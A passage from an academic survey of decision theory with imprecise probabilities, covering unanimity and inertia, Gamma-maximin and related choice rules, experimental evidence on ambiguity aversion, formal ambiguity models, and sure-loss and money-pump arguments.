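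Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) prove a version of the result in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. They require completeness only between acts whose results do not depend on the state. They also require transitivity, continuity, a preference for acts that are better in every state, and *independence*, which means that mixing two acts with the same third act does not change how they rank. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these conditions ranks acts by unanimity over one particular convex set of distributions. Savage derived a single probability function from preferences, and limiting completeness in this way yields a set of them. Relying on agreement across probabilities is a much older idea. Gilboa and Marinacci find it in Pascal's wager, where the case for a pious life is supposed to hold for any probability above zero that God exists.

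Unanimity leaves f and h unranked, which is different from the agent being indifferent between them. Adding 0.5 to both of f's payoffs makes it clearly better than the original f, so an agent who was indifferent between the original f and h should prefer the improved f to h. Under unanimity the agent does not, because the improved f is worth only 3.5 when p is 0.3.

An agent must still choose when its options are unranked. Bewley added a separate assumption, *inertia*, under which the agent stays with the status quo unless an alternative is better on every distribution. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes this as a form of caution that also prevents inconsistent sequences of choices. An agent who swapped freely between unranked options could trade f for h and then h for m, and end up one unit worse off for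 certain.

Suppose a policy pays John $10,000 if he develops heart disease within ten years and, for simplicity, that his utility is proportional to money. The expected payout is $2,500 on the lowest estimate of his risk and $5,300 on the highest. If John has no policy, he buys one only if it costs less than $2,500. If he already has one, he sells it only for more than $5,300. At a price in between, such as $4,000, he neither buys nor sells, so whether he ends up insured depends on whether he started insured. With a single probability of 0.4, he would buy below $4,000 and sell above it.

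The width of this gap depends on how uncertain John is. If he learned that the two highest estimates came from faulty calculators, it would shrink to between $2,500 and $2,700. The gap also affects whether people trade. Two people with slightly different single probabilities can always find a price that suits both, but two people with overlapping ranges cannot, because the buyer's highest price is below the seller's lowest. *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* (Rigotti and Shannon, 2005) models a whole economy of agents with Bewley's preferences.

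### Objections to inertia

The unanimity rule doesn't specify which option is the status quo. If John's policy expires in December, he could be seen as an insured man deciding whether to stop or an uninsured man deciding whether to buy. At $4,000, what he should do depends on which description is used, even though the payoffs and probabilities are the same under both.

Inertia also doesn't determine which option to choose when several beat the status quo. Someone holding a sure 2 faces this problem, and should switch, since f, g and h are each better on every distribution. Someone holding h will refuse to swap it for f or for g, but will accept a coin toss between the two.

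*Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2008) fills the first of these gaps. Ortoleva assumes that people give extra weight to whatever they already have and, with some standard conditions, derives Bewley's rule for leaving the status quo. If several options beat the status quo, the agent can choose among them using a single distribution from the set, or Gamma-maximin over a smaller set. This makes inertia a less arbitrary addition to the theory, but deriving inertia from a bias does not show that a rational person should share that bias.

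A better defence is that the status quo can carry information. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, consider an employee who does not know how much to pay into a pension. If benevolent administrators have set the default to what most people choose, accepting it may be wise. They add that such imitation can also lead everyone to the same poor choice. The defence therefore depends on how the default came about, and does not apply to one that nobody chose for a reason.

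For public policy, the most serious drawback of inertia is that it can prevent learning, as Manski argues in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*. Suppose the standard treatment for a disease cures half of patients, and a new one might cure anywhere from 30% to 90%. The new treatment is not better under every distribution, so doctors who follow inertia never try it and never learn how well it works. Manski explores an alternative in which planners divide people between treatments and adjust the shares as results come in.

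Inertia does not accurately describe behaviour either. Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, tested it on 143 students at New York University. The students first chose between pairs of gambles on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. Each student then received one of the gambles, which paid $10 for white and $4 for black, and decided whether to swap it for various alternatives from the first round. Some bags held 50 white and 50 black chips, while in others the decimals of a stock-market index would determine the mix.

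When only one of the two gambles used an unknown bag, owning the $10 gamble made students 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to choose it. When both used unknown bags, the difference was about one point and not statistically significant, although Bewley's model predicts a bias there too. The students might have shown no clear bias in that case because they treated the stock-market decimals as ordinary random numbers, but that would not explain why the bias appeared when only one bag was unknown. People may be reluctant to swap mainly when the two options are of different kinds.

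A separate assumption of inertia may also be unnecessary. Pennesi, in *Endogenous Status Quo*, argues that existing models of ambiguity aversion already predict that people will stick to the status quo whenever they have some minimal reason to.

The evidence for incomplete preferences themselves is stronger. In Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half of the subjects behaved as a generalised version of Bewley's model predicts, and neither mistakes nor distorted probabilities could account for the pattern. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, found that choices that conflict with expected utility often do not fit even flexible models of complete preferences. Their subjects sometimes randomised on purpose, in some cases because they were indifferent, in others to hedge, as in the coin toss between f and g, and in others because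 they could not rank the options.

### From unanimity to caution

Gamma-maximin is another way to decide between unranked options. Gilboa and colleagues distinguish between choices that an agent can convince others are right and choices that others cannot convince the agent are wrong. They model the first kind by unanimity, which leaves some options unranked. To rank these, they add a condition called *caution*, under which the agent takes the sure option unless the uncertain one is at least as good on every distribution. Together with some consistency conditions, caution turns unanimity into Gamma-maximin over the same set of distributions. In the example, f is worse than h on some distributions, so caution favours h.

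They accept that this is an extreme way to fill the gaps. If the credal set contains everything the evidence allows, Gamma-maximin judges each option only by the lowest expected utility that any probability function in the set gives it. An agent could instead apply the rule to a smaller subset, but would then have to explain what it left out.

Gamma-maximin also violates independence. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether you receive g or the act you choose now. Your choice matters only if the coin doesn't give you g, so it seems the coin shouldn't affect it. Without the coin, you choose h over f, because the lowest expected value of h is 4 and that of f is 3. With the coin, choosing f has an expected value of 5 on every distribution, while choosing h has one as low as 3.5, so you switch to f. Gilboa and colleagues think this can be reasonable, because f does well exactly when g does badly,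 so combining f with g removes the uncertainty and combining h with g does not. This reply is fair if you evaluate the whole gamble as a single package, but it is less convincing once the coin has landed.

### The price of permissiveness

Maximality and E-admissibility avoid this pessimism, but they may leave the agent with many options. A settler who knows nothing about the weather may plant any of the four crops under either rule. More evidence helps, because a smaller credal set never permits more acts from the same menu. The neighbour's report, for example, rules out crop A.

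An example from Bradley shows how little these rules can exclude. You know nothing about a coin's bias and must choose between two bets. The first pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The second pays £1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads, and a penny otherwise. If the coin is fair, the first bet is worth 50p and the second about 1.1p. But if the coin can never land heads, the second is worth a penny more, so both maximality and E-admissibility permit it. Gamma-maximin even requires it, since its lower expectation is a penny and the first bet's is zero. If the probability of heads were restricted to between 2% and 98%, all three rules would select the first bet. The agent's choice can therefore depend heavily on whether the set includes a few extreme distributions, and the evidence may give little guidance on whether to include them.

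Bradley concludes that maximality is necessary but not sufficient for rational choice. A vegetarian can cross the meat dishes off a menu without thinking that everything left is equally good. This seems right, although the agent will then often need a further reason to choose among the remaining options.

Jansen and colleagues propose a compromise between E-admissibility and maximality, with an adjustable tolerance. Under maximality, an act is permissible if it does at least as well as each rival under some distribution in the set, which can be a different distribution for each rival. Their rule also requires these distributions to be close enough together. In the example, h does at least as well as f only when p is at most 0.4, and at least as well as g only when p is at least 0.6, so h is permissible only if the tolerance is at least 0.2. With no tolerance the rule is E-admissibility, and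 with enough it is maximality. As with Hurwicz's α, it is hard to see what evidence could determine the right tolerance.

### Menus and computing time

Some of these rules depend on which other acts are available. The table includes two more rules that Bradley discusses. The first, which Levi recommended, uses Gamma-maximin to break ties among the E-admissible acts. The second is a version of minimax regret that compares expected utilities under each distribution instead of utilities in each state.

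| Rule | From f and h | From g and h | From f, g and h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | h | h | h |
| Maximality | f or h | g or h | f, g or h |
| E-admissibility | f or h | g or h | f or g |
| Levi's tie-break | h | h | f or g |
| Minimax regret over the set | f | g | h |

Under E-admissibility, h is acceptable when paired with either f or g alone, but not when both are available. Bradley counts this against the rule. Levi's tie-break is harder to defend, because an agent who prefers h to f and h to g will choose f or g when all three are available. Minimax regret does the reverse, rejecting h when it is paired with either alternative alone and selecting it when both are available. In its favour, it selects the sensible bet on the coin of unknown bias, which is the single-toss bet. The expected payoff of the ten-heads bet can be about 69p lower than that of the single-toss bet, but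 is never more than a penny higher.

Computing time matters when there are many acts. Finding a lower or upper expectation usually means solving a linear program, which minimizes or maximizes a weighted sum within linear constraints. By Troffaes's formulas, 100 acts require 200 such programs for interval dominance, 9,900 for maximality and 100 somewhat larger ones for E-admissibility. Interval dominance is too permissive to be the final rule, but it never removes an act that maximality or E-admissibility would keep. An analyst can therefore use it first to shorten the list with little computation, then apply a stricter rule to the remaining acts.

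## Do people avoid unknown probabilities?

Since Ellsberg's informal questioning, researchers have run hundreds of experiments on the preference for known probabilities, which they call *ambiguity aversion*. Many use a simpler problem with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Preferring to draw from the first urn, whichever colour wins, also conflicts with expected utility, because red and black cannot both have a probability below one half in the second urn.

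### How common it is

*What I Disbelieve* (2026) reports that Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets reviewed 40 urn experiments and found that slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity-averse. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, found almost the same share among 3,258 members of a representative panel of American households. Each respondent chose between two boxes and could win $15 if a purple ball was drawn from the chosen box. Box K held 50 purple and 50 orange balls, and Box U held an unknown mix. After each choice, the computer raised or lowered the chance of winning from Box K, until the respondent was nearly indifferent between the boxes. The chance of winning from Box K at that point is the *matching probability* of a bet on Box U. Someone with a matching probability of 30% is ambiguity-averse,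 because they would give up Box U for a known chance well below one half.

In this survey, 52% of people were averse to unknown probabilities, 10% were neutral, and 38% preferred the unknown box. The theory that everyone dislikes unknown probabilities is therefore wrong for more than a third of Americans, even in the kind of problem that made the theory famous.

Experimenters usually pay subjects for one of their decisions, chosen at random. This may hide some aversion to unknown probabilities, because subjects can use the random selection as a hedge. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Baillon, Halevy and Li in which this method roughly halved the measured aversion.

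Some recent experiments have found much less aversion, or none. In *Comparing descriptive and theoretical models of decision-making under uncertainty*, participants would on average pay slightly more for a lottery when more of its probabilities were unknown. *What I Disbelieve* measured how strongly people disbelieved that an outcome would occur and found that only 6.4% of participants were averse. It suggests that ambiguity aversion may be an artefact of particular experiments. That conclusion seems too strong, because a person can find black and yellow each as hard to believe as red and still prefer to bet on red, which is the preference that puzzled Ellsberg.

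### Unlikely gains and losses

Preferences shift towards the unknown box when winning is unlikely. Dimmock and colleagues also used boxes with balls of ten colours. When only one colour won, so that Box K gave a 10% chance, 60% of people preferred the unknown box. When nine colours won, 58% preferred the known one. Attitudes also tended to reverse when the same people considered hypothetical losses, and many who had avoided ambiguity now sought it.

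Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, compared these cases in one study. Each of more than 500 participants faced one kind of bet, with a one-half or one-tenth chance of winning or losing money. Participants with an even chance of winning €20 were averse to ambiguity. Those facing losses, long odds or a mixture of gains and losses were either neutral or ambiguity-seeking.

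Studies disagree about whether people avoid unknown probabilities when facing unlikely losses. Kocher and colleagues expected this aversion because of earlier work but did not find it. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, did find it when people bet on stock indices. The disagreement matters because people buy insurance mainly against unlikely losses.

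For gains, the pattern suggests that people respond too little to differences in likelihood. They treat long odds as better than they are and good odds as worse. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, measured this in 2,177 Dutch adults, whom they surveyed up to six times between 2018 and 2021. The bets paid €20 and depended on what a €1,000 investment in the Amsterdam stock index would be worth after six months:

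| Value of the investment | Average matching probability |
|---|---|
| Above €1,100 | 0.36 |
| Below €950 | 0.36 |
| Either of these | 0.42 |
| From €950 to €1,100 | 0.56 |

If people valued these bets by ordinary probabilities, the third figure would be the sum of the first two, 0.72. The median person's insensitivity was about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so when an event became 10 percentage points more likely, its matching probability rose by only about 4 points. Aversion was mild by comparison, with the median matching probability about 3 points too low at even odds.

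People vary widely around these averages. Von Gaudecker and colleagues sorted their respondents into four types. About 30% treated unknown probabilities much like known ones, 27% were clearly averse to them, 23% were mildly ambiguity-seeking, and 20% chose so erratically that their answers revealed little. Errors were common across the whole sample. In each survey, 55% of people at least once valued a bet above another that would win whenever the first did, and in other cases too.

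These errors make it hard to measure one person's attitude in a single sitting. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a study in which only 57% of people kept the same attitude to ambiguity over two months, compared with 85% for risk. In the Dutch data, the correlation between a person's aversion in the early and late surveys was 0.25. After the researchers corrected for measurement error, aversion in the early surveys predicted later aversion almost one for one. Aversion also carried over from the stock market to bets on winter temperatures, while insensitivity carried over only in part. So people seem to have a fairly stable attitude to ambiguity, but how much ambiguity they see depends on what the bet is about.

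### Why people prefer known odds

Subjects may avoid the unknown urn because they suspect the experimenter of rigging it. Researchers can test this by letting subjects choose the winning colour, so that nobody can fill the urn against them in advance. Kocher and colleagues had participants choose a colour before they knew anything about the bets, and still found aversion at even odds. Dimmock and colleagues gave 250 people the option of changing the winning colour. Fewer than 1% did so, and the group's attitudes did not differ significantly from those of 250 people without the option. In *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2013), however, a large majority of subjects were neutral when they could choose which events to bet on. Suspicion may inflate aversion in some experiments, but it does not account for all of it.

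Chip Heath and Amos Tversky proposed in 1991 that people dislike betting where they feel incompetent. In their experiments, subjects answered factual questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then chose between betting on their answer and betting on a lottery whose chance of winning matched that confidence. People tended to bet on their own judgement in fields they thought they knew well, even though its accuracy was uncertain, and on the lottery in other fields. This would explain why people avoid the urn, since they know nothing about it. However, learning more about a subject may not make people less averse. Von Gaudecker and colleagues suggest that information changes insensitivity more than aversion, and cite an experiment that supports this.

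Craig Fox and Tversky argued in 1995 that ignorance bothers people mainly when they compare it with something better known. Subjects who did not compare the two urns valued them about equally. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, suggests instead that people find it hard to price a single bet, so their prices may be somewhat arbitrary until they have something to compare it with. Equal prices would then show only that people had not yet worked out what they preferred.

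Halevy's own experiment tested whether ambiguity aversion comes from trouble with *compound lotteries*, in which one chance event sets the odds for another. Subjects named the lowest price at which they would sell a bet on each of four urns, all with ten red or black balls. They chose the colours themselves. The average prices were:

| Contents of the urn | $2 prize (104 people) | $20 prize (38 people) |
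|---|---|---|
| 5 red and 5 black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown mix | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Number of red balls drawn at random from 0 to 10 | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All red or all black, with equal chances | $0.95 | $7.74 |

The three urns other than the one with the unknown mix each give a chance of exactly one half, so anyone who multiplies the probabilities through should price them equally. Only 23 of the 142 subjects did, and 22 of those 23 also priced the unknown urn the same as the urn with five balls of each colour. Only six of the other 119 subjects priced those two urns equally. This suggested that people who avoid ambiguity are almost exactly the people who do not reduce a compound lottery to a single probability.

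Later studies found a looser connection between attitudes to ambiguity and the ability to reduce compound lotteries. In *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido report that most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects failed to reduce compound lotteries, and almost a quarter of those who did reduce them were not neutral towards ambiguity. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, found a much stronger association when people had to judge the first-stage probabilities themselves than when the experimenters stated them. Difficulty with compound lotteries probably partly explains why people avoid unknown probabilities, but some people reduce these lotteries correctly and still care whether they know the odds.

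### Four models

Economists have proposed several formal models of these choices. Below, C is the agent's credal set, EU_P(f) is defined as before, and V(f) is the value the agent puts on act f.

**Maxmin expected utility**, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, uses the same formula as Gamma-maximin:

V(f) = min over P in C of EU_P(f)

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the set C from the agent's preferences, so it need not contain every distribution that the evidence allows. Their two main axioms are *certainty independence* and *uncertainty aversion*. Under certainty independence, mixing each of two acts with the same sure outcome does not change how they rank. Full independence would also cover mixtures with acts that serve as a hedge. Under uncertainty aversion, which is the counterpart of Milnor's convexity, mixing two equally good acts never makes the agent worse off.

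**Choquet expected utility**, which Schmeidler also published in 1989, replaces probability with a *capacity* v. A capacity gives each event a weight between 0 and 1, and larger events never weigh less, but the weights need not add up. List the outcomes of f from best (x₁) to worst (xₙ), and let Aᵢ be the event that f yields xᵢ or better. Then

V(f) = Σ u(xᵢ) × [v(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ₋₁)], where v(A₀) = 0

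In Ellsberg's urn, an agent might give weight 1/6 each to black and to yellow but 2/3 to "black or yellow". The separate weights add up to less than 2/3 because the mix of black and yellow is unknown. Schmeidler requires independence only between acts that rank the states in the same order, because mixing such acts provides no hedge.

**Alpha-maxmin** gives some weight to the best case as well:

V(f) = α × min over P in C of EU_P(f) + (1 − α) × max over P in C of EU_P(f)

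Here α measures pessimism, whereas in Hurwicz's rule it measured optimism. Setting α to 1 gives maxmin expected utility.

**The smooth model**, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, considers every distribution in the set and not just the extremes. The agent has a second-order probability μ(P) for each distribution P being the right one, and values an act at

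V(f) = Σ over P of μ(P) × φ(EU_P(f))

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens out as expected utility rises, a distribution that puts the act's expected utility below average lowers the act's value more than an equally likely one that puts it the same amount above average raises it, so the agent is ambiguity-averse.

Ellsberg's urn illustrates two of the models. The utilities are again 1 for $100 and 0 for nothing, and λ is the probability of black. For alpha-maxmin, α is set to 0.56. The expected utility of bet II, on black, ranges from 0 to 2/3, so its value is 0.56 × 0 + 0.44 × 2/3 = 0.293. The expected utility of bet III, on red or yellow, ranges from 1/3 to 1, so its value is 0.56 × 1/3 + 0.44 × 1 = 0.627.

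For the smooth model, let φ be the square root and suppose that λ is equally likely to be 0, 1/3 or 2/3. Bet II scores (√0 + √(1/3) + √(2/3)) / 3 = 0.465. Squaring this turns it back into a matching probability of 0.216. The same steps for the other bets give:

| Bet | Alpha-maxmin | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|
| I: on red | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| II: on black | 0.293 | 0.216 |
| III: on red or yellow | 0.627 | 0.637 |
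| IV: on black or yellow | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Both models rank I above II and IV above III, as most of Ellsberg's subjects did, so choices among these bets cannot show which model is right. They don't even determine the numbers within one model. An example from Dembo and colleagues implies that an agent with α = 3/4 who considers every possible mix values all four bets exactly like an agent with α = 1 who puts the probability of black between 1/6 and 1/2. The second agent is more pessimistic but less uncertain.

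### Which models fit

Plain maxmin does badly outside Ellsberg's original problem. It cannot explain why so many people prefer the unknown box when winning is unlikely. It also implies that a bet on either of two exclusive events is worth at least as much as the two separate bets together, because the worst distribution for one event need not be the worst for the other. The Dutch averages show the opposite, with 0.42 for the combined bet and 0.72 for the two separate bets together. Errors may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large.

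Alpha-maxmin does better. Dimmock and colleagues rejected plain maxmin and estimated α at 0.56 for a representative American who has 60% confidence in the obvious probability. Such a person takes 60% of that probability and lets the remaining 40% fall anywhere:

| Winning colours out of ten | Range of probabilities | Value with α = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% to 46% | 23.6% |
| 5 | 30% to 70% | 47.6% |
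| 9 | 54% to 94% | 71.6% |

The same mild pessimism makes this person seek ambiguity when the odds are long and avoid it when they are good. With one winning colour, the range extends much further above 10% than below it, so the best case counts for more. The model depends on this lopsided range, though, because the researchers found that symmetric ranges did not fit.

No single model fits everyone. Dembo and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times. One asset paid off with a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. For each person, the researchers calculated how much of the budget had to be treated as wasted for a model to account for the choices. Expected utility accounted for the choices of 28.6% of people with less than 10% waste. Using the better-fitting of two alternatives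 for each person raised that share to 50%. Of these two, alpha-maxmin fitted better for 42.9% of people, and a model that assumes a single probability but not expected utility fitted better for 44.8%. The best values of α were mostly just above one half, which again suggests mild aversion.

They did not test the smooth model, because these choices cannot separate the curvature of φ from the scale of utility. Halevy's urns provide some indirect evidence for it. If people apply φ to stated probabilities as well as unknown ones, then among the three urns with known odds, they should price the one with five balls of each colour highest and the one with balls of only one colour lowest. Halevy classed 58 of the 142 subjects under the smooth model and another 58 under a model by Uzi Segal, in which people distort the probabilities at each stage of a compound lottery. He classed 25 under expected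 utility and one under maxmin. But 47 of the 142 subjects gave prices that no model predicted exactly, and Halevy assigned them to the nearest model. Some versions of maxmin make no prediction about compound lotteries, so the count of one is weaker evidence against maxmin than it seems.

People may have beliefs about what an urn with an unknown mix probably contains. Researchers who assume that people look only at the best and worst cases may mistake these beliefs for an attitude to ambiguity. To measure such beliefs, Wyngaarden, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of risky and ambiguous decisions*, designed a lottery task and ran it with 53 people in person and 300 online.

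### Investments and insurance

Ambiguity aversion could explain why many households own no shares. Over a range of prices, an investor who follows maxmin will neither buy a share nor bet against it, much as John would neither buy nor sell his insurance.

The Dutch survey offers some support. People averse to unknown probabilities were 23 percentage points less likely to own risky assets than people who treated unknown probabilities much like known ones. The gap fell to 8 points after von Gaudecker and colleagues controlled for education, income, wealth, risk aversion and numeracy. That is still sizeable, given that only 20% of the sample owned such assets, but some other trait could explain both the attitude and the investments. Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen's review of earlier experiments, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), found mixed results on whether such attitudes predict behaviour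 outside the laboratory.

The case for applying ambiguity aversion to insurance is weaker. Kocher and colleagues note that theorists have used it to explain how much insurance people buy and to argue for rapid cuts in carbon emissions. Both arguments concern losses, often unlikely ones, and Kocher and colleagues found no ambiguity aversion among their subjects for such losses. A government may still have good reasons to be cautious about climate change, but it cannot assume that its citizens share the aversion built into these models.

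### Error or taste?

Several findings suggest that ambiguity aversion is partly a mistake. In Halevy's experiment, nearly all the subjects who priced the three equivalent urns equally were ambiguity neutral. Subjects who had taken advanced mathematics were about twice as likely to price every $2 bet at exactly $1. In the Dutch survey, the people closest to neutrality were the most numerate, and 56% of them had a degree or similar qualification, compared with 33% of the averse group.

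Dimmock and colleagues found more ambiguity aversion among college-educated Americans than among other Americans. In the experiments by Abdellaoui and colleagues, the people who reduced compound lotteries but still were not neutral toward ambiguity all came from the more quantitatively skilled part of the sample. The review *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* adds that people may keep making ambiguity-averse choices after recognising that these choices are inconsistent, as Ellsberg had observed informally. Unknown probabilities also don't seem to make people more careless. Dembo and colleagues found that their 154 subjects, who didn't know all the probabilities, were about as consistent as 168 who did.

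So it is hard to dismiss a mild preference for known odds as bad arithmetic, but insensitivity to likelihood is harder to defend. The average Dutch respondent valued a bet on a sharp rise in the stock market as much as a 36% chance of €20, and valued a bet on a sharp fall equally, but valued a bet that paid in either case only as much as a 42% chance. Owning the first two bets pays the same as owning the third, so someone who priced each bet separately would pay far more for the first two than for the third.

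## Can an agent with imprecise probabilities be exploited?

Pricing bets inconsistently is a mistake partly because others can profit from it. A trader could sell the average Dutch respondent the bet on a sharp rise and the bet on a sharp fall, then buy back the combined bet for much less. Philosophers apply a similar test to theories of rational choice. It counts against a rule if following it can leave someone certain to do worse than they could have done. Imprecise credences seem to fail this test because they can let people turn down both sides of a bet.

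### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a bookie who offers two bets on some claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both | win $5 | win $5 |

The bookie offers A, waits for an answer, and then offers B. The agent knows this in advance, learns nothing about H in between, and has utility proportional to money. If H has probability x, A is worth 15 − 25x and B is worth 25x − 10. Someone with a precise credence accepts A if x is below 0.6 and B if x is above 0.4, so they always accept at least one.

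Suppose the agent's credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If the agent considers each bet separately, maximality and E-admissibility permit refusing both, even though accepting both would guarantee a gain of $5. The agent loses no money by refusing, but Elga thinks that passing up the $5 is plainly irrational. He admits that he has no further argument for this and invites readers to agree.

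The agent could avoid the problem by betting as if the probability of H were 0.45, the midpoint of the range. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it is also too vague to justify a price of exactly $45.

### Looking ahead

Gamma-maximin also seems to recommend refusing both bets when each is considered on its own, since each has a negative lower expectation. But an agent who knows that both are coming can work backwards from the second choice. After accepting A, taking B guarantees $5, while refusing B has a lower expectation of −5. After refusing A, taking B has a lower expectation of −7.5, while refusing it yields 0. So the agent will take B only if it has taken A. The first choice is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, and the agent accepts both bets. Several philosophers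 pointed this out, and Elga conceded it in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

According to Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, this reply assumes the agent is certain that it will choose rationally later, that its beliefs about H will not change, and that it will remember its first choice. Chandler proves that under these conditions, an agent who follows Gamma-maximin always accepts at least one of the bets.

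Maximality and E-admissibility fail even then, because they do not determine the second choice, so the agent cannot predict it. Suppose the agent thinks it will take B with probability one half, whether or not it accepts A. Accepting A is then worth 10 − 12.5x and refusing it is worth 12.5x − 5, so refusing is better if x is above 0.6. Both rules therefore permit the agent to refuse A and later refuse B.

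Mahtani (2016) objects in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that people with imprecise credences usually cannot predict their own choices. If someone offers them a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day, they waver and could easily have given the opposite answer. Mahtani compares this to guessing whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets. She takes such wavering to be the mark of an imprecise credence, so a defence that relies on predictable choices does not cover the people with imprecise credences it was meant to defend.

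This objection is good against Gamma-maximin as a description of people, but weaker against Gamma-maximin as a standard for ideal agents. An ideal agent's imprecision could instead appear as a gap between its buying and selling prices, like John's for his insurance policy. That behaviour is perfectly predictable, even though no single probability is consistent with it.

### Judging choices together

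Supporters of the more permissive rules can argue that a series of choices may be irrational even if each choice in it is not. Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* treats a credal set as a vague belief that each of its distributions makes precise in a different way. An act is definitely permissible if it is permissible under every distribution, and definitely impermissible if it is permissible under none. Otherwise, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

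Refusing A is permissible on distributions that give H a probability of at least 0.6, and refusing B on those that give it at most 0.4. So it is indeterminate whether either refusal on its own is rational, but refusing both is definitely irrational because no distribution permits it. Elga wanted this verdict, but it gives no answer to an agent deciding whether to refuse B.

Elga objects to judging a whole series of choices together, using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, the bookie offers her B after she has refused A. In another, B is the only bet on offer. Her beliefs about the rain and the payoffs from B are the same in both, so Elga argues that if she may refuse B in one, she may refuse it in the other. She could plan to take B if she refuses A, but Elga replies that a rule against breaking plans is implausible if she doesn't mind breaking them. Refusing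 A also can't make her more confident of rain, since her own choice is not evidence about the weather.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, including the assumption that an agent's choices over time should never add up to something worse than another series it could have chosen. They argue that when the bookie offers B, the agent can no longer change its answer to A, so it should make the best choice still open to it. This argument would be convincing if the agent hadn't expected B, but Elga's agent knew from the start that B would be offered.

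### Money pumps and memory

A similar dispute arises over incomplete preferences. In the earlier example, event E has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Act f pays 10 if E happens and nothing otherwise, h pays a sure 4, and m pays one less than f in either case. The agent prefers f to m but cannot rank h against either. Suppose the agent holds f, and a trader offers it h in exchange for f, and then m in exchange for h. The agent may accept both trades and end up one unit worse off whether or not E happens. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that the agent finds individually acceptable but that together guarantee a loss.

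The money pump against incomplete preferences is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Someone with cyclic preferences wants to make every swap, whereas someone with incomplete preferences is merely free to. Ryan Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) argues that the money pump argument against intransitive preferences is the more serious one. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) also note, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, that pumps against incompleteness need more assumptions.

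One such assumption is that what the agent may choose at any point depends only on the options still available, not on how it got there. An agent who rejects this can follow the rule that, once it has given up f, it never accepts anything worse than f. It will then keep h when the trader offers m. The agent loses nothing by its own standards, since it does not prefer m to h.

Elga's argument about Sally applies here too. Someone who had always owned h could permissibly swap it for m, so why should this agent refuse? One answer is that when its preferences permit either option, the agent needs another way to choose, and avoiding a sure loss is a good reason to consider its earlier choices. Ignoring her earlier choices can cost Sally money even if breaking a mirror does not.

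In a more general version of this rule, the agent picks one distribution from its credal set, updates it on new evidence, and uses it to make every choice in the series. This is close to a principle that the philosopher Brian Weatherson calls "Caprice". Each choice made this way is E-admissible, and no other series of choices would have been certain to do better. But throughout the series the agent behaves exactly as if it had a precise credence.

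### Opaque sweetening

Incomplete preferences are also puzzling in a single choice. Suppose you cannot rank being a lawyer against being a poet, and an extra dollar of salary would not settle the matter. A fair coin will decide your career, and you can choose between two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

The sweetened gamble gives you the same chance of each career, plus a dollar. You should therefore prefer it according to *stochastic dominance*, the principle that you should prefer a gamble that gives you the same chances of better outcomes. Yet whichever way the coin lands, you will not prefer its outcome to the plain gamble's. Some philosophers conclude that you need not prefer the sweetened gamble beforehand either. This puzzle is called *opaque sweetening*.

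One argument for that conclusion is that you may defer to your better-informed future self. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference doesn't work for every attitude. If one gamble pays a bonus on heads and another pays the same bonus on tails, you know you will prefer one of them once the coin has landed, but you should still be indifferent now.

Their own argument uses an apple, an orange and some poison. The apple is better than the poison in every respect, so you should not care whether a fair coin gives you the apple on heads and the poison on tails, or the reverse. The same is true of the orange and the poison. Using transitivity and the sure-thing principle, they prove that you should also not care which side of the coin gives you the apple and which gives you the orange. So if you swap the two fruits and then improve both, the new gamble must be better than the original. Ellsberg's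 subjects violate the sure-thing principle when the probabilities are unknown, but the principle is harder to reject for a fair coin.

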